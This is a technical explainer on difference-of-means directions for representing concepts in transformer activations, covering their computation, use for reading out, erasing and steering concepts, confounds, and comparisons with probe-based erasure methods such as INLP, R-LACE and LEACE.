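# Difference-of-means directions as a baseline for representing a concept in transformer activations

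## What a difference-of-means direction is and how it is computed

A difference-of-means direction is a vector that represents a concept inside a neural network. To compute one, a researcher runs the network on two labelled groups of texts, such as texts about women and texts about men, records the network's internal vectors, averages them within each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Researchers use such directions to detect a concept in a language model, remove it, or steer the model's output towards it. They also call the method difference-in-means, diff-in-means or mass-mean. Because it needs no training, it is a natural baseline for methods that need more computation to find a direction.

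### Activations and concept directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds for one token after a given layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as states of a "residual stream". Each token has a running vector, and every layer takes a linear map of it as input and adds its output to it. The activation after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

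Individual numbers in that vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from or write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A direction, which mixes many coordinates, is therefore a better candidate for representing a concept than any single coordinate.

The idea is older than transformers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted the vectors within each pair, and extracted the single direction that explained most of the variation among the ten differences. On the simpler "she" minus "he" axis, occupation words such as "homemaker" and "nurse" lay near the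 "she" end, while "maestro" and "skipper" lay near the "he" end.

Researchers now call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some that way. One counterexample to the strong form is that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form is hard to refute, and according to the survey, a claim about a linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset.

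Any two groups of texts give a difference-of-means vector, even if the texts were assigned to the groups by coin toss. A researcher therefore still has to test whether the vector represents the concept.

### The recipe

1. Collect two groups of texts. Group 1 has the concept; group 0 lacks it or has its opposite.
2. Choose a layer and a token position.
3. Run the model once on each text and store the activation at that place.
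4. Average the stored activations within each group. Call the averages μ₁ and μ₀.
5. Subtract them: δ = μ₁ − μ₀.
6. Divide by the length, u = δ / ‖δ‖, to get a vector of length one.

The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of δ. Some uses need only the unit vector u, while others also need ‖δ‖.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed difference-of-means directions from toy film reviews, with positive reviews in one group and negative reviews in the other. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the review's adjective within each group and subtracted one mean from the other. They held out the activations over the verb for testing.

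Sometimes there is no natural group 0. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the common workaround of subtracting the mean of the whole dataset, including the examples of the concept, from μ₁. This gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the difference between the means of the examples and the non-examples. If a share p of the dataset belongs to group 1, the overall mean is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and subtracting that from μ₁ leaves (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

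Computing the direction takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) per text, plus some addition. It doesn't require fitting a classifier or choosing a learning rate or stopping point. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, compared several ways of finding a gender direction. R-LACE, which trains a projection against a linear classifier, usually took him a few hours, while he described the difference of means as "extremely cheap to compute".

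### Four uses and a worked example

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Group 1 consists of (4, 1) and (6, 3), and group 0 of (1, 0) and (3, 2). The group means are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so the difference of means is δ = (3, 1). Its length is √10, about 3.16, so the unit vector u is about (0.95, 0.32).

The dot product x·u (multiply matching coordinates and add up) measures how far an activation x lies along the direction u. In the example, the two points in group 1 score 4.11 and 6.64, and the two in group 0 score 0.95 and 3.48. A threshold halfway between the groups' mean scores, at about 3.79, classifies all four correctly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the same dot product to tell true statements from false ones, after centring the data so that the threshold falls at zero.

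**Erasing.** The vector (x·u)u is the part of x that lies along the direction. Subtracting it gives

x′ = x − (x·u)u

and the result has a read-out of exactly zero. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this operation mean projection when u comes from the difference of means. In the example it sends both group means to the same point, (−0.1, 0.3). That always happens: the means differ by δ and by nothing else, so removing everything along δ removes the whole difference between them.

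The shared point (−0.1, 0.3) is a long way from the overall mean of the data, m = (3.5, 1.5). Plain erasure sets the component along u to zero, and zero may be a value that the model hardly ever produces. The centred form sets it to the average instead:

x′ = x − ((x − m)·u)u

Both group means now equal m. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) makes the same correction in its eraser by adding a constant that restores the overall mean, and proves that when the group means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess.

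| Activation | Group | Read-out x·u | After plain erasure | After centred erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | 4.11 | (0.1, −0.3) | (3.7, 0.9) |
| (6, 3) | 1 | 6.64 | (−0.3, 0.9) | (3.3, 2.1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.95 | (0.1, −0.3) | (3.7, 0.9) |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 3.48 | (−0.3, 0.9) | (3.3, 2.1) |

The choice between the two forms makes no difference to a linear classifier on stored vectors, since one is a constant shift of the other. It can matter inside a running model, because later layers process the edited vector, and the centred form is not necessarily less damaging. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting feature maps to zero in image-recognition networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Those were whole feature maps in a convolutional network, so the result is only a reason to check both forms in a transformer.

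**Adding.** The edit x′ = x + au moves an activation along the direction by an amount a, towards group 1 if a is positive and towards group 0 if it is negative. Researchers call this steering when it is done while the model is generating text. A useful reference value is a = ‖δ‖, which moves the mean of group 0 exactly onto the mean of group 1. In the example, (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 2). Marks and Tegmark scaled their truth direction this way, so that adding it once moved the mean activation of false statements to that of true ones. Flipping the sign of u reverses the effect of steering but does not change the result of erasing.

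**Patching.** Here the researcher takes two inputs, A and B, and gives B's activation the component along u that A's activation has:

x′ = x_B + ((x_A − x_B)·u)u

The part of B's vector at right angles to u stays the same. The model then continues from the edited vector, and the researcher checks whether its output resembles the output for A, as it should if u captures everything that separates the two inputs. With x_A = (4, 1) and x_B = (1, 0), patching gives (4, 1), which equals x_A because the two points differ by exactly δ. With x_B = (3, 2), it gives (3.6, 2.2), which has the same read-out as A but still matches B at right angles to u.

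Comparing two directions takes one more quantity, the cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of v and w equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the example, the direction with the widest gap between the two groups is (1, −1), and a classifier that maximizes this gap would choose it. Its cosine similarity with δ is only 0.45, although both directions separate the four points perfectly. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 0.3 is far above chance.

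### Where to take the activation

The direction can represent different things depending on the layer and token position the activations come from. For example, Fabien used the pair "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". A model that reads from left to right has identical activations on "but" in both sentences, because they are the same up to that point. On the pronoun, the difference in activations includes the two words' different embeddings, so a direction computed there may represent little more than "this token is *her*". On the final "is", the words match again, so any difference must come from information that the layers carried forward from the pronoun.

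Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which layer and token position to take activations from. They asked LLaMA-2 models to label as TRUE or FALSE the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true version about Toronto, and recorded how much the answer shifted. The activations that mattered were over the city name, the last word of the statement, the full stop after it, and the very end of the prompt. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they then used the layer 15 activations over the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the largest variation in the data sometimes reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" clustering together whether they were true or false.

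A direction is also specific to the layer it was computed from. Fabien found that gender directions from different layers of the same model can have small cosine similarities, so a direction computed at one layer can't be assumed to work at another.

### Confounds and matched pairs

A difference of means picks up every average difference between the groups, whether or not the labels had it in view. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the linear representation hypothesis as a sum, in which an activation is the total of one vector for each concept present. If that holds even roughly, it is easy to work out what ends up in δ. Say that 60% of the texts about women mention a hospital and 20% of the texts about men do. Then

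δ = (c_female − c_male) + 0.4 c_hospital

where each c is the vector for one concept. A concept that is equally common in both groups cancels out. One that is commoner in one group leaks in, in proportion to the gap. Reading out with this δ would score a man on a hospital ward as somewhat female, and erasing it would remove some information about hospitals.

The usual remedy is to use matched pairs, in which each text in group 1 has a partner in group 0 that differs only in the concept, as in the two sentences about a favourite colour. Every other topic then occurs equally often in both groups. The four points of the worked example form two such pairs, (4, 1) with (1, 0) and (6, 3) with (3, 2). The points in each pair differ by (3, 1), which is why erasure left the partners in the table with identical vectors.

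In practice, the ten gender pairs used by Bolukbasi and colleagues did not give parallel differences. They name three causes: different pairs carry different associations, some words have second meanings (such as "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation"), and the word counts behind the vectors contain chance variation. The choice of pair also affected accuracy. The difference between "she" and "he" correctly sorted 92% of the words that crowd workers had listed as gendered by definition, while the difference between "Mary" and "John" correctly sorted only 75%.

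Matching also controls only what the texts contain, not what the model infers from them. Fabien tested the colour sentences by checking whether the model's next word leaned towards "pink", so the difference between the paired sentences includes the stereotype. Whether the stereotype belongs in a "gender direction" depends on what the researcher means by gender, and researchers use the term differently. Lee and colleagues note that one study of gender looked at turning "king" into "queen", while another looked at biased continuations of sentences about a nurse. These two behaviours could easily correspond to different directions.

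For many concepts, nobody can write pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. An alternative is to add a second dataset in which the confound has the opposite correlation with the concept. For example, Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. It was 0.85 for simple statements placing a city in a country and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted. Pooling the two sets cancels much of the component that represents probable wording, and classifiers that Marks and Tegmark built from pooled data generalised better to other topics.

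The results of interventions were less consistent. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B to accept false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). Adding negated city statements to the city data raised the difference-of-means direction's score from 0.77 to 0.85. When the direction was computed from statements that one number is larger than another, adding the "smaller than" versions lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. Balancing out a known confound therefore seems to be good practice, but it doesn't always strengthen the direction's effect.

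The direction also depends on the surrounding prompt. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well on average. Two researchers' directions for the same concept can therefore both work and still have only a modest cosine similarity.

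### Labels, outliers and sampling error

Random labeling errors do less harm than systematic ones. If the groups are equally large and a random share e of the texts in each is mislabeled, the computed difference is (1 − 2e)δ, which is shorter than δ but points the same way. As an example of systematic errors, EleutherAI, a research group, gives truth labels that reflect human misconceptions. The difference of means then tracks what people believe, and more data will not correct it.

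Outliers can shift a mean substantially. Changing (6, 3) to (6, 23) in the worked example changes δ to (3, 11), which has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the original. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose the Tukey median as a more robust centre. It is the deepest point in the cloud, meaning that any hyperplane through it leaves a large number of data points on each side. They prove that it is close to optimal in the worst case, but it is very slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions, and they recommend the ordinary mean in practice.

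Sampling error affects every difference of means, since the averages come from a finite number of texts. For independently drawn texts the expected squared distance between the computed δ and the true one is

V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀

where n is the number of texts in a group and V is the variance within that group, summed over all coordinates. The error shrinks as the groups grow and is larger when the texts within a group vary more. Because V adds up over every coordinate, small errors accumulate in a long vector. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has activations of 4,096 numbers. Suppose that each number varied within both groups with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true δ had length 10. With 100 texts per group the computed direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the true one, and with 1,000 texts about 0.96. Real activations are less regular than this, and Braun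 found that the rate at which steering vectors settle differs from one dataset to the next.

Matched pairs also help here. The relevant variance is that of the differences between partners, which is smaller when partners share their sentence structure and topic. In the worked example, one matched pair gives δ exactly, whereas the unmatched pair (4, 1) and (3, 2) gives (1, −1).

Nearly all the gender datasets in this literature have only two labels, male and female, but the computation extends to more groups, with up to k − 1 directions to remove for k groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used three groups, the third made up of gender-neutral words chosen for their low similarity to the "he" minus "she" vector. A direction computed from male and female labels represents the contrast between two sets of words, and is not evidence of how a model represents people whom neither label describes.

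## Directions learned from a classifier

Researchers often find a concept direction by training a linear classifier, also called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe scores each activation by its dot product with a weight vector. That vector is the probe direction, and researchers use it in the same ways as δ. The two directions usually differ because training selects the weights that sort the texts most accurately, and a direction can sort texts well without pointing from one group's mean to the other's.

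### The probe direction

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives the probe direction as a formula. It looks for the direction v along which the gap between the group means is largest relative to the spread within the groups, so it maximizes

(v·δ)² / (vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σv ∝ δ, and therefore, up to length,

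w = Σ⁻¹δ

Fitting the labels by least squares gives the same direction. Let X hold one centred activation per row and y the labels (1 or 0). The least-squares weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. If a share p of the N texts belongs to group 1, then Xᵀy = Np(1 − p)δ and XᵀX = N(Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ). The δδᵀ term changes only the length of the weight vector, so the weights are again proportional to Σ⁻¹δ.

When the coordinates vary independently, multiplying δ by Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its within-group variance. A coordinate that differs little between the groups can then outweigh one that differs a lot, if it hardly varies within a group.

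For example, if δ = (3, 1) as before, and the variance within each group is 9 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second, the probe direction is (3/9, 1/0.25), or about (0.33, 4). It points almost entirely along the second coordinate, although the group means differ three times as much along the first. Its cosine similarity with δ is about 0.39. If both groups are normally distributed and equally large, the two directions compare as follows.

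| Direction | Accuracy when used to classify | Gap between the means left after erasing it | Accuracy of a new classifier after erasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, (0.33, 4) | 87% | 92% | 69% |
| Difference of means, (3, 1) | 71% | 0% | 50% |

The probe is 16 percentage points more accurate than the difference-of-means direction. But erasing the probe's direction leaves most of the difference between the class means, and a second classifier can use what remains.

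Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), the classifiers that researchers mostly use as probes, have no such simple formula. If the groups are normally distributed with a shared Σ, logistic regression approaches Σ⁻¹δ as the data grow. If the groups are perfectly separable, many boundaries separate them, and the SVM's boundary depends on a few borderline texts. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, also changes the direction. In least squares with a squared penalty of strength λ, the direction becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, which turns towards δ as λ grows. In the example, λ = 10 raises the cosine similarity with δ from 0.39 to 0.97. Two researchers who both report "the probe direction" may therefore have quite different vectors.

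Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, studied the same divergence in image-recognition networks. They proved that scaling up one coordinate of every activation by a factor of γ scales up the matching coordinate of δ by the same factor, but shrinks the matching weight in an unpenalized logistic regression by that factor. The classifier's predictions stay the same, but its weight vector moves away from the direction in which the activations differ.

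They also measured the divergence in trained networks. In one dataset, they printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions and compared activations with and without the timestamp. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and in all three datasets where they controlled the concept, the difference of means had a higher cosine similarity with the true concept direction than the SVM weights did, although the SVM weights separated the groups better. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the "true direction" was built from pairs of inputs with and without the concept. For erasing or steering, though, the change that the concept causes is arguably the right target.

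### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built an erasure method, INLP, from repeated probes. For a concept with two labels it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations and take its weight vector w.
2. Erase the component along w from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and remove its direction too.
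4. Continue for a fixed number of rounds, or until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

The second step, which gives the method its name, projects every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. Each new weight vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones because the data no longer vary along those directions. The projections from all rounds therefore combine into a single matrix P, which the researcher can apply to new activations.

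After one round the first classifier no longer works, but a different classifier can still succeed, as the 69% in the table shows. Fisher's formula gives the number of rounds needed to make the group means equal. The first round removes Σ⁻¹δ, the second removes a combination of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ, and each later round adds the next power of Σ⁻¹. The means become equal only when some combination of the removed directions equals δ, which takes as many rounds as there are different variances among the principal axes of Σ on which the groups differ. The example has two variances, 9 and 0.25, so it takes two rounds, which remove the activations entirely. If every axis had the same variance, the probe direction would coincide with δ and one round would be enough.

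INLP tends to run for many rounds on real activations because they have hundreds or thousands of axes with different variances. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe word embeddings and 300 to remove it from biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer. These counts don't support their conclusion that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace, because in the Fisher model a single direction carries the whole gap however many rounds INLP needs.

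Every extra round also deletes a dimension that may hold other information. The 2020 paper points out that an orthogonal projection moves the activations as little as possible for a given classifier, but this doesn't guarantee that the full sequence of projections removes as little as possible.

### R-LACE

Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the sequence of classifiers with a contest between a classifier and a projection. The classifier chooses weights θ to predict the labels as well as possible, and the projection P removes k dimensions so as to make the prediction as bad as possible:

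min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here the sum runs over the texts and ℓ is a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. INLP solves only for the classifier, then removes the classifier's direction from the activations. R-LACE chooses P to make the loss as high as possible for a classifier trained after P is applied.

The set of allowed projections is not convex, so gradient methods can get stuck in it. An orthogonal projection has only eigenvalues of 0 and 1, which means it either deletes each eigenvector or keeps it entirely. The average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging one that keeps only the first coordinate with one that keeps only the second gives a matrix that halves both. R-LACE therefore enlarges the set to include all such averages. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0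 and 1 and have a fixed sum, so a matrix in it can delete part of a direction.

The algorithm alternates between the two players:

1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises the loss.
3. Move P back to the nearest point of the Fantope, by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. A numerical search finds the shift that gives the right sum.

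At the end, the algorithm rounds P to a proper projection. On GloVe, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations. After every 1,000 batches, they froze P, trained a new classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the P with the highest loss. They needed these checks because alternating steps can circle the solution without settling, and their objective did not converge smoothly. They report that every long enough run still passed through a P that reduced the classifier to guessing the majority label. The relaxation seems to do little harm, since in a run with k = 6, six eigenvalues of the learned matrix were close to 1 and the rest were close to 0.

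For linear regression no search is necessary. The paper proves that the best single direction to remove is

v = Xᵀy

Once P has removed Xᵀy, the projected activations have no covariance with the labels, so the squared error is smallest when θ is zero and the regression predicts the average label. That error equals the variance of the labels. No projection can make the minimum error larger, because θ = 0 gives this same error under any projection.

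With centred data and two labels, Xᵀy equals Np(1 − p)δ, as in the least-squares calculation above, so the R-LACE solution for squared error is exactly mean projection. Pahde and colleagues obtained the same direction by fitting each coordinate of the activation as a linear function of the label. With two labels, the fitted coefficients reduce to μ₁ − μ₀.

R-LACE uses the logistic loss for classification, and the 2022 paper gives no closed-form solution for it. Belrose and colleagues later proved that when the groups have equal means, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Removing the difference-of-means direction δ makes the means equal, so it solves the logistic version too.

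### Why the best predictor is not the best direction to remove

Ravfogel and colleagues use the regression case to prove that INLP is not optimal. INLP first removes the direction of the best regressor, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, but the direction it should remove is Xᵀy. The two coincide only if δ lies along a principal axis of Σ. Otherwise, INLP removes a direction that predicts well but leaves some covariance with the labels, so it has to remove more directions.

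They also identify a class of problems where INLP does work optimally. In these problems, the score of a direction v is vᵀAv / ‖v‖² for some fixed symmetric matrix A. The highest-scoring direction is then the leading eigenvector of A, and removing it leaves the second eigenvector as the best available. Removing any other single direction would not lower the best remaining score further. Partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the direction with the greatest covariance with the labels, has this form. With two labels and centred data, that direction is once again δ. *Null It Out* had compared INLP with partial least squares and correctly called the latter less suited to classification, but its first direction is the one INLP should remove to erase a concept.

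Fisher's ratio replaces the length of v in this form's denominator with the spread within the groups. A direction can therefore score highly because activations vary very little along it within either group, even if most of the difference between the groups lies along other directions.

Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of both papers, discussed the discrepancy in a comment on LessWrong. He wrote that R-LACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, and that the team was surprised when this failed for classification. He explained that removing the subspace that encodes a concept most saliently does not generally leave a subspace free of the concept. He added that INLP has to remove many dimensions even when tested on its own training data. Overfitting, where a probe learns accidental features of its training texts, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

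In the 2022 paper's experiments, removing one R-LACE direction was enough to eliminate linearly readable gender information from GloVe and BERT vectors, while INLP needed more than 20 directions for GloVe and about 100 for BERT. Ravfogel also acknowledged in the comment that both methods rely on correlations between activations and labels. One can construct cases where the subspace they find is far from the one that generates the concept. The same caution applies to δ, which is computed from the same labels.

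### How researchers use these methods now

INLP remains common despite these results. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning mean projection or LEACE. Not all of those papers use INLP, so the count is only a rough sign of its popularity. To remove grammatical information from BERT, Dobrzeniecka et al. applied 240 to 779 projections with INLP and 12 to 45 with mean projection.

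Some current work uses INLP for analysis. *Reason to Rote* (2025) uses it to remove an intermediate entity from a model's activations, and needed at most three rounds. Three rounds can still remove many directions, because a classifier with many labels has one weight vector per label and each round can delete all of them. Other papers use INLP as a baseline. *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026) fits it on 400 labelled examples per unit, and *MANCE* (2026) groups it with LEACE as a linear method, alongside newer erasers that target nonlinear information.

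R-LACE has largely given way to closed-form methods such as LEACE, which *MPSelectTune* (2026) presents as a later variant of R-LACE and *LIBERTy* (2026) evaluates as the state of the art. R-LACE is still useful for testing whether a classifier needs a particular direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to activations that distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Across five models, erasure reduced probe scores from between 0.80 and 0.97 to between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. INLP lowered the scores gradually, with the largest drop in the first round.

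Cho and colleagues warn against inferring from the R-LACE result that a model represents correctness in one dimension. For any concept with two labels, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop a linear classifier from telling the labels apart, even if the model uses eight dimensions to compute the answer. To estimate how many dimensions the model uses, they swapped subspaces of increasing size between correct and incorrect examples, and got the best results with one to five dimensions.

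## Why equal class means leave a linear classifier nothing to use

One direction is enough for two labels because the usual linear classifiers can only use a difference between the groups' mean activations. A concept is linearly guarded when no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds if and only if every group of texts has the same mean activation.

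A loss is convex if its value at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of its values at those scores. The logistic loss, the squared error and the hinge loss (which support vector machines minimize) are all convex. The error rate is not convex, which matters when the data contain outliers. The theorem holds for groups of any shape, even if their spreads differ, as long as each group contains some of the texts and has a finite mean.

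### The proof

A linear predictor gives an activation x the score w·x + b. Suppose that the groups have equal means.

1. The average score of a group is w·μ + b, where μ is the group's mean activation.
2. Because the loss is convex, the group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. This is Jensen's inequality.
3. If both groups have the same mean m, they have the same average score, w·m + b.
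4. The predictor's average loss is therefore at least the loss from giving every text the score w·m + b. That is a constant guess, so the predictor can't beat the best constant guess.

To prove the converse, it is enough to find one convex loss for which unequal means help. The logistic loss is the easiest. Let p be the share of texts in group 1 and y the label (1 or 0). The best constant guess gives every text the probability p. At that guess, where w = 0, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is the average of (p − y)x, which equals

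−p(1 − p)δ

If δ isn't zero, moving w slightly along δ gives the predictor a lower loss than the constant guess. The same argument works for any number of groups, though there are more terms to track.

Because of this gradient, a logistic regression that starts from the best constant guess takes its first step exactly along δ. It turns towards the probe direction only as training continues.

Belrose and colleagues list two more conditions equivalent to equal class means. One is that every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. The other, which they call statistical parity, is that every linear function of the activation has the same average in each class. Because this parity covers only averages, the share of each class with values above a given threshold can still differ.

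The theorem applies to a finite set of texts as well as to a whole population. If a researcher computes δ from 1,000 texts and erases it, a new logistic regression trained on the same 1,000 texts cannot reduce its training loss by using non-zero weights. New texts have slightly different means, so a small gap between the class means reappears.

### Why δ is the only single direction that works

With two labels, the covariance between activation and label is a multiple of δ, so all the information a linear predictor can use lies along one line. EleutherAI showed in a post on erasure with known labels that, with more than two labels, the covariance with each label is a multiple of the mean activation of texts with that label minus the mean of all the other texts.

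Suppose an edit replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. The gap between the group means becomes Pδ, so the edit guards the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. For an orthogonal projection that removes a single unit vector v, the remaining gap is

δ − (v·δ)v

Removing a direction v by orthogonal projection makes the class means equal only if v points along their difference, δ, or directly against it. So δ is the only direction, up to sign, whose removal by orthogonal projection guards a two-label concept against linear classifiers. *LEACE* notes that mean projection meets this condition, and that spectral attribute removal, another closed-form method, is equivalent to mean projection when there are two labels.

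Erasing a direction close to δ leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gap between the class means, where c is the direction's cosine similarity with δ. This fraction shrinks slowly as c approaches 1. The table assumes two normally distributed groups of equal size, with means 2 apart and independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1. Before erasure, the best classifier is 84% accurate.

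| Cosine similarity of the removed direction with δ | Gap left | Accuracy of a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 56% |
| 0.999 | 4% | 52% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

So if R-LACE removes one direction and succeeds completely, that direction must be δ or −δ. A large part of its computationally intensive search therefore approximates a vector that a researcher can compute by subtracting one class mean from the other.

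In practice the two can still differ, because R-LACE's optimization doesn't converge smoothly. Accuracy is also a coarse signal for when to stop. In the table, removing a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to δ still allows 56% accuracy when the groups are equal in size. If 70% of the texts belonged to one group, a classifier using the same gap would beat always guessing the larger group by less than 0.01 percentage points. A researcher who stopped once accuracy reached the majority rate could therefore stop well short of δ.

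The two directions also differ if the researcher computes them from different finite samples of texts. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts per group, the computed δ had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the true one. Two estimates from independent samples would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.92 with each other, even though each is exactly right for its own texts. If R-LACE removes more than one direction, δ only has to lie in the space spanned by the removed directions.

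Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on BERT vectors of short biographies. R-LACE brought gender prediction close to chance with a small edit, while their closed-form method brought it to chance and ran about 100 times faster.

### LEACE, the smallest edit that guards

The condition Pδ = 0 requires the edit to remove δ but doesn't determine where it puts the rest of the activation. Orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point on a hyperplane perpendicular to δ. Projecting onto a different hyperplane can change the activations less on average.

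In an example from *LEACE*, the first coordinate x₁ and the label z are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ differs on average between the groups, so mean projection sets it to zero. Replacing x₂ with a copy of x₁ also erases the concept, since x₁ is independent of the label. This reduces the mean squared change from 2 to 1 because x₁ predicts part of x₂.

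LEACE finds the best such replacement for any data. For two labels the derivation is short. Let S be the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both groups pooled, and assume it has an inverse. Row i of P, written pᵢ, produces coordinate i of the output. To leave that coordinate unchanged, the row would have to be eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For centred data, the mean squared change in the coordinate is

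(pᵢ − eᵢ)ᵀS(pᵢ − eᵢ)

LEACE minimizes this subject to pᵢ·δ = 0. A Lagrange multiplier gives

pᵢ = eᵢ − δᵢ S⁻¹δ / (δᵀS⁻¹δ)

where δᵢ is coordinate i of δ. Stacking the rows and restoring the overall mean m gives the whole edit:

x′ = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = S⁻¹δ

Each coordinate is a separate problem, so giving some coordinates more weight than others doesn't change the solution. Belrose and colleagues prove that this solution minimizes the mean squared change for every norm that comes from an inner product. Their general formula works for any number of labels. It whitens the activations (rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions), projects them orthogonally, and then undoes the whitening.

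The vector w = S⁻¹δ points the same way as Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of a least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe direction to estimate how strongly an activation expresses the concept, then moves the activation along δ to remove the concept. Mean projection uses δ for both steps. LEACE's edit is an oblique projection, meaning that it generally doesn't move points at right angles to the surface they land on. The two methods coincide when δ lies along a principal axis of the data.

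The best possible edit uses the true label instead of an estimate. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE. For two labels, EleutherAI reduces it to

x′ = x − (y − p)δ

If the groups are the same size, this subtracts δ/2 from every activation in group 1 and adds δ/2 to every activation in group 0. The two means become equal, and each group keeps its shape.

In the example from the previous section, δ = (3, 1), the groups are the same size, and the within-group variances are 9 and 0.25. With the overall mean as the origin, group 1 has its mean at (1.5, 0.5). An activation from that group might lie at (4.5, 0.5).

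| Method | What determines the distance moved | Where (4.5, 0.5) ends up | Mean squared change over all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | Read-out along δ | (0.3, −0.9) | 10.6 |
| LEACE | Read-out along the probe direction | (2.4, −0.2) | 4.5 |
| Oracle LEACE | True label | (3, 0) | 2.5 |

The activation was 3 above its group's mean on the first coordinate. Oracle LEACE preserves that deviation exactly, LEACE preserves most of it, and mean projection removes nearly all of it. All three methods move the activation only along δ, but they move it very different distances here because the groups vary widely along the first coordinate, so a single text's position along δ is a poor predictor of its label.

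LEACE makes a smaller edit than mean projection, but it needs an estimate of S, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for activations of 4,096 numbers. Mean projection needs only two averages. Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, which orthogonal projections around the origin never do. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of a model, activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. To fix this, they mixed LEACE's matrix with that of an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would have increased the total variance. The mixture still guards the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that send δ to zero also sends δ to zero.

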